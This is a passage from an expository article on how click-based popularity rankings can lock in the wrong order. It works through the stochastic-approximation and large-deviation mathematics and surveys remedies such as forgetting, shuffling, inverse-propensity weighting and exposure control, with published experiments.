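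But the noise never dies out, so the convergence theorems for shrinking steps no longer apply. *Stochastic approximation to understand simple simulation models* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2013) restates a theorem by Norman that applies instead. If the expected change in the score x varies smoothly with x, and the size of individual changes stays under control, then for any fixed time t on the equation's clock, the score after t/ε clicks gets arbitrarily close to the equation's solution at time t as ε tends to zero. If that solution approaches a stable rest point, then for any fixed and large enough T, the score after T/ε clicks will very probably be near that point when ε is small.

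Both statements concern a fixed stretch of the equation's time, which corresponds to a number of clicks of order 1/ε. The usual proof bounds the distance between the score and the solution by a constant that depends on the stretch's length. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), this constant typically grows exponentially with that length, so the bound is useless over infinite time.

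A strict ranking violates the smoothness condition at a tie. But while B stays on top, A's click chance is a constant 3/7, so the theorem applies until the items swap.

### How far the score wanders

While B is on top, A's score hovers around 3/7, or 0.429. The items swap when it passes 0.5, which is 0.071 higher. Each click multiplies the score's old deviation by 1 − ε and adds new noise with variance ε²p(1 − p), where p = 3/7. The two effects balance when

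variance = ε p(1 − p) / (2 − ε)

At ε = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.035, so the swap point is 2 standard deviations away and A soon reaches it. At ε = 0.001 the standard deviation is 0.011 and the swap point is 6.5 standard deviations away. *A Central Limit Theorem for Families of Stochastic Processes* (Norman and Graham, 1968) gives conditions under which such a score is approximately normal when ε is small and many clicks have passed.

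When A is on top, its score fluctuates around 3/4, which is 0.25 from the swap point. That distance is 8 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and 26 at ε = 0.001. A forgetting rate that soon removes B from the top therefore almost never removes A.

### How long the wrong order lasts

The normal curve describes ordinary fluctuations well but rare ones only roughly. Rare ones are the subject of large deviations theory, and *A weak convergence approach to large deviations for stochastic approximations* (2025) traces the version for constant steps to Freidlin. The theory assigns each path out of a basin a number, which is higher the more the clicks along the path must depart from their usual frequencies. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) shows that the chance of leaving within a fixed time shrinks like e^(−V/ε), where V is the smallest such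 number among paths that leave within that time. The average time to leave also grows exponentially in 1/ε. *Finite Sample and Large Deviations Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithm* (2024) uses conditions from Kushner and Yin's 2003 textbook to show in the same way that an algorithm near its target stays there for a very long time.

For two items in a strict ranking, we can calculate V. Let p be the trailing item's click chance. At each score y between p and ½, find the nonzero θ that solves

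1 − p + p e^θ = e^(θy)

and integrate θ over y from p to ½. For A to displace B the cost is 0.0206, and for B to displace A it is 0.283. On the cheapest path, A's share of the incoming clicks rises gradually from 3/7 to 4/7 as its score nears the tie. A burst of 14 consecutive clicks on A would also do it at ε = 0.01, but that is far less likely.

Adding the chance that a swap sticks gives these approximate averages:

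| Forgetting rate ε | Clicks before A displaces B | Clicks before B displaces A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | 150 million |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 300 trillion |
| 0.005 | 15,000 | 10²⁷ |
| 0.002 | 10 million | 10⁶⁴ |
| 0.001 | 400 billion | 10¹²⁶ |

Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 keeps B on top about 300 million times as long. A site that chose a small ε to keep scores steady could therefore have the wrong item on top for as long as the site exists.

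The table also helps explain why equal weights lead to lock-in. When all clicks count equally, a list with n clicks has a step size of about 1/n, so the wait for a swap grows roughly like e^(0.0206n). This wait soon exceeds the number of clicks it takes for the step size to shrink further.

Forgetting works this well here because A is 1.5 times as appealing as B. No single ε suits both this list and one whose items are almost equally appealing. With appeals of 0.51 and 0.49, ε = 0.01 and β = 1.09, the estimate for news lists, the swap point is a third of a standard deviation away when B leads and 0.9 standard deviations away when A leads. The items then keep changing places, and B is on top about 35% of the time.

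### Which limit comes first

Suppose that B starts on top, ε is tiny, and someone asks which item will be on top in the long run.

If we fix the equation's time and let ε shrink, B is on top, because the score follows the mean dynamics, which never carry it out of B's basin. If we instead fix ε and let the number of clicks grow, A is almost always on top. At ε = 0.01, B is on top for about five visitors in a trillion over the long run, and this fraction falls to zero as ε shrinks.

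Izquierdo and Izquierdo call the first case the long run and the second the ultralong run. In their example, people play one of two strategies, Hawk or Dove, and occasionally copy someone who did better. The mean dynamics lead to an even split, but in the random process the whole population is certain to end up playing Hawk if anyone plays it at the start, because nobody can copy a strategy that has disappeared. Starting from an even split, the chance that everyone plays Hawk after 100 steps is 46% with 6 people and 0.6% with 12. The even split is certain to end, but in a large population it lasts longer than anyone could observe.

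The same problem arises in Norman's work on learning, where *Slow Learning with Small Drift* notes that one approximation "clearly becomes useless for larger values of n" because the process eventually concentrates at 0 and 1.

The smooth model has an ultralong run of this kind, which differs from its long run. With α = ½ and equal weights, A's share is certain to converge to 69%. With a constant ε, A's score settles around 69% but eventually leaves. If A gets many clicks in a row, each one multiplies B's score by 1 − ε, so B's chance of the next click shrinks geometrically. These chances add up to a finite total, so there is a positive probability that nobody ever clicks B again. (With equal weights, B's share falls only like 1/n, so its chances add up to infinity.) Since an item can be shut out this way from any starting point, one item is certain to take every click from some time on.

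The average wait for B to disappear, however, grows roughly like exp(0.5/ε), so at ε = 0.01 it exceeds 10²⁰ clicks. In practice the answer is still 69%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Marmet (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size*, studies processes that can go extinct. He proves under some conditions that the distribution of the state, given that extinction hasn't happened yet, concentrates on the interior attractors of the mean dynamics as the step size shrinks.

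Germano and Sobbrio take both limits together in one version of their search-engine model, where the latest visitor has weight 1/(κ + 1) and κ grows with the number of visitors. In a list with several attractors, the result would depend on how fast κ grew. If the number of visitors grew like κ², the list would stay in its first basin. If it grew faster than e^(Vκ) for every V, the list would have time to reach the most durable one.

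### Items that arrive late

Forgetting also affects how long a late arrival takes to catch up. Suppose B has been alone on a site for 10,000 clicks when A appears below it, and β = 1.4. If all clicks have equal weight, B's lead shrinks by one click per 29 visitors, as calculated earlier, so A needs about 290,000 visitors to overtake B. With a constant ε, A's expected score passes one half after about 3.4/ε clicks (340 at ε = 0.01), however long B had been there.

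When new items keep arriving, researchers study how the clicks divide among all the items rather than the final order of a fixed list. Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer do this in *Scale-free network growth by ranking* (2006) for a growing network in which each new web page links to older pages, with links playing the role of clicks.

Let one new item arrive at a time, followed by m clicks, and let the chance of a click on the item at rank R be proportional to R^(−a). (The rank exponent a measures position bias, like β, but the advantage of one place over the next now shrinks further down the list.) Suppose first that the site lists the oldest item first. The R-th item to arrive then stays at rank R for ever. When there are t items, each click goes to it with probability

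R^(−a) / (1 + 2^(−a) + … + t^(−a)) ≈ (1 − a) R^(−a) t^(a−1)

for a below 1. Adding up these chances while the list grows from R to N items gives the expected clicks on item R:

k ≈ m × ((1 − a)/a) × [(N/R)^a − 1]

For large k we can ignore the −1 and solve for R. The fraction of items with at least k clicks is then R/N, which is proportional to k^(−1/a). The fraction with exactly k clicks is the rate at which this falls, so

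fraction with k clicks ∝ k^(−(1 + 1/a))

Click counts follow a power law with exponent 1 + 1/a. With a = ½, m = 10 and 10,000 items, the oldest item gets about 1,000 clicks, the 100th oldest about 90, and the 5,000th about 4.

The formula replaces the number of clicks with its average, as mean-field derivations do. It also requires fixed ranks, but a popularity ranking reorders its items. Fortunato and colleagues argued that old items usually have the most links anyway, and found the same exponent in simulations with a million items. Janssen and Prałat later proved this exponent for *a* between 0 and 1 in *Rank-Based Attachment Leads to Power Law Graphs*.

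Their argument for a popularity ranking is short. Let each item start with one click, let each arrival bring one more, and let C_k be the fraction of items with more than k clicks. These items fill the top of the list, so they attract a fraction C_k^(1−a) of new clicks. Their number grows by one whenever somebody clicks an item that has exactly k clicks, which gives

C_k = C_(k−1)^(1−a) − C_k^(1−a), with C_0 = 1

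For large k, the solution falls like k^(−1/a). With a = ½, C_1 is 0.38, so 62% of items never get a second click.

When a is above 1, the sum in the denominator stays finite as the list grows, and the leader keeps a fixed fraction of all clicks. At a = 1.6, the value that Fortunato and colleagues found in search logs, that fraction is 44% if the oldest item leads. Janssen and Prałat point out that almost no item then gets any clicks. If clicks instead fall by a constant factor β per place, items far down the list get even fewer. At β = 1.09, a very long list receives about 61,000 clicks on average before the item in place 100 gets its first.

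### What a power law does not reveal

A heavy-tailed distribution of clicks can arise without rich-get-richer feedback. Fortunato and colleagues get the same exponent whether the site ranks items by clicks or by a fixed label unrelated to clicks. If an item always beats the same proportion of rivals, its rank grows in proportion to the length of the list, and adding up its chances of being clicked leads to the same power law. The exponent therefore reflects how steeply attention falls with rank, and we can't use it to tell whether clicks determine the rank.

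The classic rich-get-richer model, in which newcomers choose an item with probability proportional to its count, produces a power law with exponent 3. If the probability is instead proportional to the count raised to a power α, as in the smooth model, only α = 1 gives a power law. Fortunato and colleagues see it as an advantage of ranking that every positive value of the ranking exponent a gives a power law.

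The rule for placing new items matters more. Janssen and Prałat show that if the newest item always goes on top, the most-linked item has only about log N links, because no item stays on top long enough to collect more. In *Protean Graphs with a Variety of Ranking Schemes*, they also let old items disappear as fast as new ones arrive, and the exponent is still 1 + 1/a for ranking by age, popularity or a fixed label. Under ranking by age, a new item goes through what they call a "midlife crisis", in which it first loses links as its neighbours disappear and gains them only once it has outlived enough of the items above it.

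### How long new pages wait

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tried to measure how much search engines delay new pages. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links in the first snapshot received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

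These figures show that links go to pages that already have many, but, as Cho and Roy recognise, they don't show that search engines are responsible. They also don't show that the leading pages were increasing their share of links. If links followed a power law with exponent 2.1, as other studies of the Web found, the top fifth of pages would already hold roughly 86% of all links.

Cho and Roy therefore turned to a model. Let P be the fraction of web users who like a page, and Q the chance that a visitor likes it. Each visit comes from a random user, so P grows at a rate proportional to the number of visits times Q − P. If people only follow links, visits are proportional to P. If they only use a search engine that ranks by popularity, visits are proportional to P^(9/4). Cho and Roy derive this exponent from the findings that clicks fall as rank^(−3/2) in AltaVista's logs and that rank falls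 as popularity^(−3/2) across the Web.

A page with Q = 1 that one user in 100 million likes at the start becomes popular within 25 units of time when users find pages by surfing, and after 1,650 when they find them through search, 66 times as long. Once its popularity starts to rise, the page becomes popular almost at once. *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze et al., 2007) cites this delay as an example of how severely the loop can hold back new pages.

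The factor of 66 depends heavily on the starting value. In the search model the wait is proportional to P^(−5/4) at the start, but under surfing it grows only with the logarithm of 1/P. Keeping Cho and Roy's other numbers, the times until half of all users like the page are:

| Users who like the page at first | Surfing only | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 18 | 1,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 16 | 93 |
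| 1 in a million | 14 | 5 |

A page with one fan per million users therefore does better under search. The two models send a page equally many visits when about one user in 220,000 likes it. Cho and Roy estimate that Google started slightly above that level, at one in 200,000. The model supports the claim that popularity rankings bury unknown pages, but the length of the delay depends mostly on how unknown the page is.

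Popularity also correlates only very weakly with quality among new pages, as Pandey, Roy and colleagues note in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. This is a reason to promote some new pages deliberately.

### Why varied queries soften the bias

Cho and Roy's model has one list that everybody sees. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested its prediction in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, using Yahoo link counts for 28,164 websites and traffic from people who had installed the Alexa browser toolbar. If traffic grows like (number of links)^g, the surfing model predicts g = 1, and the search model predicts 1.8 using Fortunato and colleagues' measurements or 2.25 using Cho and Roy's. The observed value was about 0.8 over the part of the data that a power law fits. A site with ten times as many links had about 6 times the traffic, while the search model predicts 60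 to 180 times.

Their explanation is that people search for different things. Suppose each page has probability h of matching a given query, and the engine sorts only the matching pages by popularity. With h = 0.001, when the 500th most popular page matches a query, it has on average half a page above it and comes first 61% of the time. In a single list with a = 1.6, the most popular page would get about 20,000 times as many clicks as the 500th, but with these varied queries it gets only about 1.4 times as many. In general, the top 1/h pages get nearly equal traffic, and clicks fall like rank^(−a) only below them.

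Real queries differ in how many pages they match. When Fortunato and colleagues used the distribution of match counts from 200,000 AltaVista queries, their simulation reproduced the traffic data over four orders of magnitude in the number of links.

The study compares sites at one time, so it doesn't show how any site's traffic grew. Toolbar users may not be typical, and the study matched a whole site's traffic with the links to its home page. The model also assumes that popular pages match no more queries than unpopular ones, although a page that matches many queries has more chances to become popular. Still, these problems would have to be large to hide an exponent of 1.8. McCurley's *Income Inequality in the Attention Economy*, a Google Research study, also concludes that search engines spread attention more evenly than surfing does, while the rich get slightly richer over time.

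The feedback loop is strongest where everyone sees the same items, as on a front page or a chart. If a shop sorts its search results by sales, a product that ranks below the bestsellers overall can still come first for a narrow query, and the clicks it gets there count towards its score.

### How much real rankings change

Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of ranking*, followed 30 rankings over time, including universities, companies, English words and online platforms, and measured how often items entered or left each list. Five lists had no newcomers during the period. In lists with high turnover only the top was stable, whereas lists with low turnover were also stable at the bottom. Online social systems, such as software projects on GitHub ranked by daily popularity and readers of the *Guardian*'s website, had the fastest turnover.

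A stable top does not by itself show lock-in, because Iñiguez and colleagues reproduce the pattern without any feedback from popularity. In their model, a randomly chosen item sometimes jumps to a random place, and a newcomer sometimes replaces a randomly chosen item. Each jump shifts the items between the old place and the new one. Few jumps cross the top of the list, so items there drift slowly. At the top 1% mark, the drift is about a fifth as large as in the middle.

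The leaders' stability therefore doesn't show by itself that clicks keep them there. Rapid turnover doesn't show that feedback is absent either, because a ranking by daily popularity discards each day's clicks overnight, so even a strong loop within each day would not affect the next day's order.

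## How can a ranking use clicks without locking in the wrong order?

Forgetting old clicks lets a better item overtake sooner, but visitors still click more on whichever item ranks higher. Other remedies change how much each visitor adds to an item's score on average, and so change which orders can last. In the worked example with β = 2, B can stay on top because it gets 4/7 of the clicks when it is there. A remedy removes this lock-in only if it makes A's score rise faster than B's even while B is on top.

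### Showing some visitors a different order

Suppose the site shows the popularity ranking in reverse to a fraction ρ of visitors, picked at random. While B leads, A's chance of the next click becomes

(1 − ρ) × 3/7 + ρ × 3/4 = 3/7 + 9ρ/28

In the mean dynamics, the rest point on B's side of the tie therefore moves up from 3/7 as ρ grows, reaching 1/2 at ρ = 2/9. Above that fraction, the order with B on top is no longer terminal and A wins every run. But raising ρ also lowers A's share at the rest point on A's side, to 3/4 − 9ρ/28. At ρ = 2/9 this share is 19/28, or about 68% instead of 75%.

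Showing the reverse order to a smaller share of visitors still helps. If one visitor in ten sees it, B ends on top in 14% of runs instead of 21%. The threshold is 7% at β = 1.6 and 34% at β = 3, and it approaches one half as β grows or the items become more alike. With appeals of 0.51 and 0.49 and β = 2, it is 47%, so the list is shown in almost random order.

The benefit of doing this forever is doubtful. In the position-based version of the example, where visitors average 0.80 clicks with A on top and 0.70 with B on top, the threshold is one visitor in five. Reversing the list for that many visitors lowers the average to 0.78. Without the remedy, B ends on top in 19% of runs, and the average over all runs is also about 0.78. The remedy spreads the loss evenly across runs but doesn't reduce it.

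A site can do much better if it shuffles the list for a few visitors and ranks only by their clicks. A gets 33/56 (59%) of those clicks on average, whichever item leads, so any fraction of shuffled traffic, however small, eventually puts A on top. If the site shuffles the list for 1% of visitors, A leads after 10,000 visitors in about 96% of runs. The drawback is that the ranking ignores clicks from the other 99%.

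### Promoting items that nobody has seen

Pandey and colleagues proposed a gentler kind of shuffling for search engines. Their engine keeps a pool of pages that no monitored user has visited. For each place in the results, it takes a random page from the pool with probability r and otherwise the next most popular page. It can also reserve the top result for the most popular page. They recommend r = 0.1, so about one result in ten comes from the pool. They put these pages in random places because users might learn to skip a fixed slot for them.

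In simulations of a community with 10,000 pages, giving some places in the ranking to unseen or randomly chosen pages improved the average quality of the pages people visited. Promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random, because when few places are available, the site gains most by using them for pages it has no data on. The benefit disappeared when the average page got a thousand visits a day, since people discover pages quickly at that level of traffic.

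They also tested the idea on 962 volunteers over 45 days. Their site listed 1,000 jokes and quotations, and they replaced each item within 30 days. Visitors could rate the items they opened as funny, neutral or not funny. One group saw the items sorted by funny votes. The other saw the same kind of list, but with unseen items in random order from place 21 down. In the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 1.6 times as large in the second group as in the first. But each group shared a single evolving list, so the experiment compares only two lists, and some of the gap could be luck.

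This kind of promotion solves a different problem from lock-in between two known items. In the model used by Pandey and colleagues, a page's popularity can only rise, and any page that lived forever would eventually become as popular as its quality warranted, so promotion shortens the wait. In the worked example, the site would stop promoting A after its first click, and B's lead would then be as durable as before.

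### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The clicks from ordinary visitors become usable if the site corrects them for position. In the position-based model, the chance of a click at place k is the examination chance e_k times the appeal u_i. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, count such a click as 1/e_k clicks. The expected credit per visitor is then

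e_k × u_i × (1/e_k) = u_i

and the place has cancelled. (Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting, the propensity being the chance of observing something.) If the score is the average credit per visitor so far, its mean dynamics are ds_i/dt = u_i − s_i. Each score has one rest point, the item's own appeal, and the other items no longer affect it.

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) shows that this holds for any sequence of rankings, including one that the site builds from the same scores. In its simulation of 30 news articles, the error of the plain click counts stayed at around 0.25 however many readers arrived, while the error of the weighted scores fell towards zero. When one side got a head start because the first readers were all right-leaning and the next ones all left-leaning, the plain counts were affected most,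 and the weighted ranking was no less fair than without the head start. The simulated readers followed exactly the click model that the correction assumes, so the simulation checks the correction's arithmetic but not whether real readers follow that model.

### How accurate the weights must be

The site doesn't need the exact weights to get the order right. In the worked example, suppose a click on the lower item counts c times as much as a click on the top one. The table shows how much A's expected credit per visitor exceeds B's.

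| Weight c of a click on the lower item | With A on top | With B on top | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | −0.14 | either item may stay on top |
| 1.5 | +0.38 | +0.07 | A stays on top |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.29 | A stays on top |
| 4 | −0.25 | +1.14 | the lead changes forever |

With B on top, A gains on B when 3c/7 exceeds 4/7, so any weight c above 4/3 keeps the ranking from locking in B. With A on top, A keeps its lead as long as c/4 is below 3/4, so c must also be below 3. A weight above 3 penalises whichever item leads, as in the reversed list.

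Multiplying a click's weight by c for each place down the list makes the effective position-bias factor β/c, and the test for terminal rankings applies with β/c in place of β. For two items, the right order is certain if c lies between β divided by the ratio of their appeals and β multiplied by it. With appeals of 0.51 and 0.49 and β = 2, that range is only 1.92 to 2.08. A rough correction therefore prevents large mistakes but can't reliably sort near-equal items. It can still rule out many wrong orders of a long list. For the ten items with appeals 10% apart, 13,122 orders could last at β = 1.3 without correction. If the site corrects as though β were 1.2, the effective factor is 1.08 and only the right order can last.

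### The price in variance

Weighting adds noise because it makes rare clicks count for a lot. When A is on top, its credit from one visitor has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. When A is second and visitors examine that place half the time, its credit is 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 4 × 0.3 − 0.36 = 0.84. The site then needs 3.5 times as many visitors to measure A as precisely. At a place that only one visitor in ten examines, it needs about 24 times as many.

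These variances are finite, so the convergence theorems still apply, but the early scores can be worse than uncorrected ones. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranking trained on plain clicks beat one trained on weighted clicks when there was little data. With more data, the weighted version kept improving, while the plain version stopped because more clicks can't remove a systematic error.

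A common compromise is clipping, which sets a minimum for e_k so that no click counts more than some maximum. Clipping brings back part of the position bias for the lowest positions. It also protects against underestimating small examination chances, which Joachims and colleagues found could do a lot of harm, whereas overestimating them did little.

They tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the site swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen place among the first 21. The moved result's click rate in its new place, divided by its click rate at the top, estimates how likely visitors are to look at that place relative to the first. The smallest estimate was about 0.12, so a click there counted roughly eight times as much as one at the top. They then trained a ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks and compared it with others by interleaving,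 which merges two rankings into one list and records which ranking's results visitors click. The new ranking won 87 queries and lost 48 against the engine's hand-made ranking. It won 95 and lost 60 against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights. They trained only one round, so the test doesn't show what happens when the site repeats the process on clicks from its own corrected rankings.

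### Giving each item its share of attention

Even a ranking with the right order can give two nearly equal items very different amounts of attention. Morik and colleagues describe a site with ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles, where 51% of readers want only the right-leaning articles and 49% want only the left-leaning ones. Sorting by true appeal puts all ten right-leaning articles on top, so a difference of two percentage points leads to a large difference in exposure.

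Their algorithm, FairCo, treats exposure as something to control directly. It sums the examination chances that each group of items has received, divides by the group's average appeal, and compares the groups. Items from a group that is behind get a bonus proportional to the cumulative shortfall, and the site sorts by

estimated appeal + λ × shortfall

where λ sets the strength of the control.

In the position-based version of the worked example, suppose each item is its own group and the appeals are already known. Each visitor who sees A on top adds 1/0.6 to A's total and 0.5/0.4 to B's, so B falls behind by another 0.42. At λ = 0.01, the value Morik and colleagues used throughout, B's bonus outweighs the gap in appeal once its shortfall passes 20, after about 48 visitors. B then gets the top place for one visitor, which reduces its shortfall by 1.67, and four more visitors with A on top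 restore the shortfall. From then on, B is on top for one visitor in five. A averages 0.9 units of exposure per visitor and B averages 0.6, in proportion to their appeals.

The cumulative shortfall stays near 20, so the average shortfall per visitor shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visitors. Morik and colleagues prove this rate for any past imbalance, provided that exposure is scarce enough for a group at the bottom to fall behind. In the mean dynamics, the control makes the boundary between the two orders attract the process instead of repelling it. The list keeps switching between the two orders, but the fraction of time it spends in each converges.

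Visitors average 0.78 clicks, the same as when the site randomly reverses the order for one visitor in five. In both cases the site sees both items in both positions, so it can keep checking its estimate of the position bias. FairCo itself takes the position bias as given.

Exposure is also only a stand-in for what providers want. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Exposure* that a restaurant gains more from appearing at mealtimes than at other hours. If B got its turns on top when few people were ready to order, the controller would count the exposure as fair while B earned less than its share. Their algorithm balances estimated income instead, but they tested it only in simulations based on advertising and shopping logs.

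### Ordering by estimated appeal

A more direct remedy is to sort by an estimate of each item's quality instead of by clicks. If the site knew that A was better, it would always show A on top. The drift would then be 3/4 − x at every share x, without a jump, so A's share would have to converge to 75%.

*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* studies ranking products by quality when purchase counts are visible, where quality is the chance that someone who tries a product buys it. The paper proves that, under this ranking, position bias increases expected purchases because the best products get the extra attention, and that expected purchases never fall as the counts build up.

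Ranking products to maximise purchases from the next visitor, as the "measure and optimize" rule in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* does, can lead to fewer purchases overall than ranking them by quality. *On the Optimality and Predictability* gives an example with three products in which the best one is initially unattractive. The next-visitor rule puts a more attractive product first and gets slightly more purchases from the first visitor (0.463 against 0.458). Over two visitors, the quality order gets more (0.975 against 0.946) because an early purchase of the best product makes later visitors more likely to try it.

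Both rules assume that the site knows each item's quality. It can estimate quality by dividing purchases by trials, which removes most of the position bias if position affects only what people try. But an item needs trials to get an estimate. Suppose a site has room for only one item, shows each item once, and from then on shows whichever has the higher ratio of clicks to showings. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, A gets no click and B gets one. A's ratio is then zero and B's always stays above zero, so the site shows B forever. Longer lists have the same problem below the point where visitors stop looking, so a site that sorts by estimates still has to promote some items at random.

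The site can also weaken the feedback from the counts it displays. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* suggests showing the square root of past purchases instead of the count itself. If visitors respond in proportion to the number they see, this changes the feedback exponent α from 1 to 1/2. With a fixed order, the market then has one stable split instead of a monopoly. It is an open question whether people would respond this way to an unfamiliar number.

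### What no correction can recover

Weighting works only if an item has some chance of being examined. If nobody looks below the tenth place, items there get no clicks to weight. Li and colleagues build such a cutoff into their click model, and Morik and colleagues recommend promoting items at random when visitors don't explore far enough.

Trust in the ranking causes a subtler error. Suppose that 40% of visitors click the top item whatever it is, while the rest follow its appeal. B on top then gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 clicks per visitor. A, in second place with an examination chance of one half, gets 0.3 clicks, which the usual weight turns into 0.6. B keeps its lead although the site has the examination chances exactly right. The site has to subtract the clicks that come from trust before it rescales. For the top place the credit is

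(click − 0.4) / 0.6

where click is 1 or 0. Its average is 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, as it should be. An unclicked item on top now loses credit.

Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, shows that corrections of this type can go no further. The reason is short. At place k, a correction gives some credit g for a click and some credit h for no click. If P(u) is the chance of a click on an item of appeal u, the expected credit is

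h + (g − h) × P(u)

We can choose credits that make the average credit equal the appeal u for every item only if the click probability P(u) is a straight line in u, such as e_k × u or 0.4 + 0.6u.

In the one-click model, A's chance of a click when it is on top is 2u_A/(2u_A + u_B), which flattens as u_A grows and also depends on B. Weighting lower clicks by 2 therefore doesn't fully correct for position, and A's average credit is 3/4 when it is on top and 6/7 when it is below. A's credit is still 1.5 times B's in both orders, so the site ranks the two correctly. Ranking can thus work with biased estimates as long as their order is right, but exposure control also depends on the estimates' values.

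The main alternative is to fit a full model of clicking to the log and take the appeals from the fitted model. Oosterhuis notes that the true parameters give the best fit on average, but other parameters can fit equally well, as in the earlier log with B always on top. Oosterhuis also objects that most papers that prove their corrections unbiased then clip the weights in their experiments.

### Corrections in use

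*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) reports a field test at Zalando, a European online fashion shop. The ranking model received each article's position as an input during training, so it could attribute some clicks to position instead of to the article. When ranking, it received the same default position for every article. In a randomised test lasting several weeks, the average popularity of the first six recommendations fell by 5.7%, and the number of articles that made up the top tenth of interactions rose by 3.1%. Customer engagement and financial results did not change significantly.

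The shop had also tried stronger versions of the correction offline. The strongest cut the popularity of recommendations by almost 15%, but measured relevance fell by 2.7%. This would be expected if better articles already tended to rank higher, because the model could then wrongly attribute some of their appeal to position and discard it. After the launch, the skew of popularity across articles was 2.5% lower, though Dzhoha and colleagues caution that traffic and stock also changed. The test shows that correction can spread attention without hurting sales, but not whether any article had been locked in unfairly.

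Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, treat this mixing of position and appeal as the central difficulty. They first predict each item's old rank from its known features, such as how well its text matches the query, and keep the part of the rank that the features don't explain. This leftover can't separate position from appeal by itself, because it contains no independent reshuffling of the items. Rankings are noisier for some items than for others, such as new items or those with rare queries, so they use this variation and combine the leftover with the features when fitting the clicks. The method beat existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data without any shuffled traffic. It depends on the noise being unrelated to what makes people click. That is a strong condition for a list sorted by clicks,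 because an unexplained high rank may reflect appeal that the features miss.

The noise from weighting also makes each update risky. Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), develops training methods that guarantee with high probability that a new ranking is at least as good as the current one. An early version relied on a correct click model, while a later one gives a guarantee even if users behave adversarially. Such a guarantee suits a site whose ranking is already good, but it does little to prevent lock-in. Leaving B on top always satisfies it, and a log with few clicks on A gives little evidence for a change.

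### Better rankings, less informative clicks

In Ma's search model, a better ranking leads fewer people to look past the first result, which leaves less data for correcting the order. Ma calls this loss of data a "winner's curse", and it arises even though neither the users nor the site makes a mistake.

The clicks that remain are ambiguous too. Someone who looks at one result and leaves may have trusted the ranking from the start, found a good item, or given up on the list in disappointment. A later purchase helps tell these cases apart. Ma also trains a ranking on how far users read instead of what they clicked. On public logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, its results matched expert judgements more closely than those of comparable rankings trained on clicks. Ma cites earlier work on the same logs in which standard corrections for position did not consistently improve that match.

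Suppose a site uses inverse weighting and its list has settled with A on top. If visitors' growing trust in the ranking cuts their chance of examining second place from 1/2 to 1/10, the variance of B's weighted credit rises from 0.64 to 3.84, so the site needs six times as many visitors to measure B equally well. If the site instead keeps the old weight of 2, the leftover position-bias factor is 10/2 = 5, well above the 1.5 at which a wrong order can last. This would not displace A, but a worse new item that reached the top by luck could stay there. The site would therefore have to rerun the swap experiment that measured the examination chances whenever the ranking improved.
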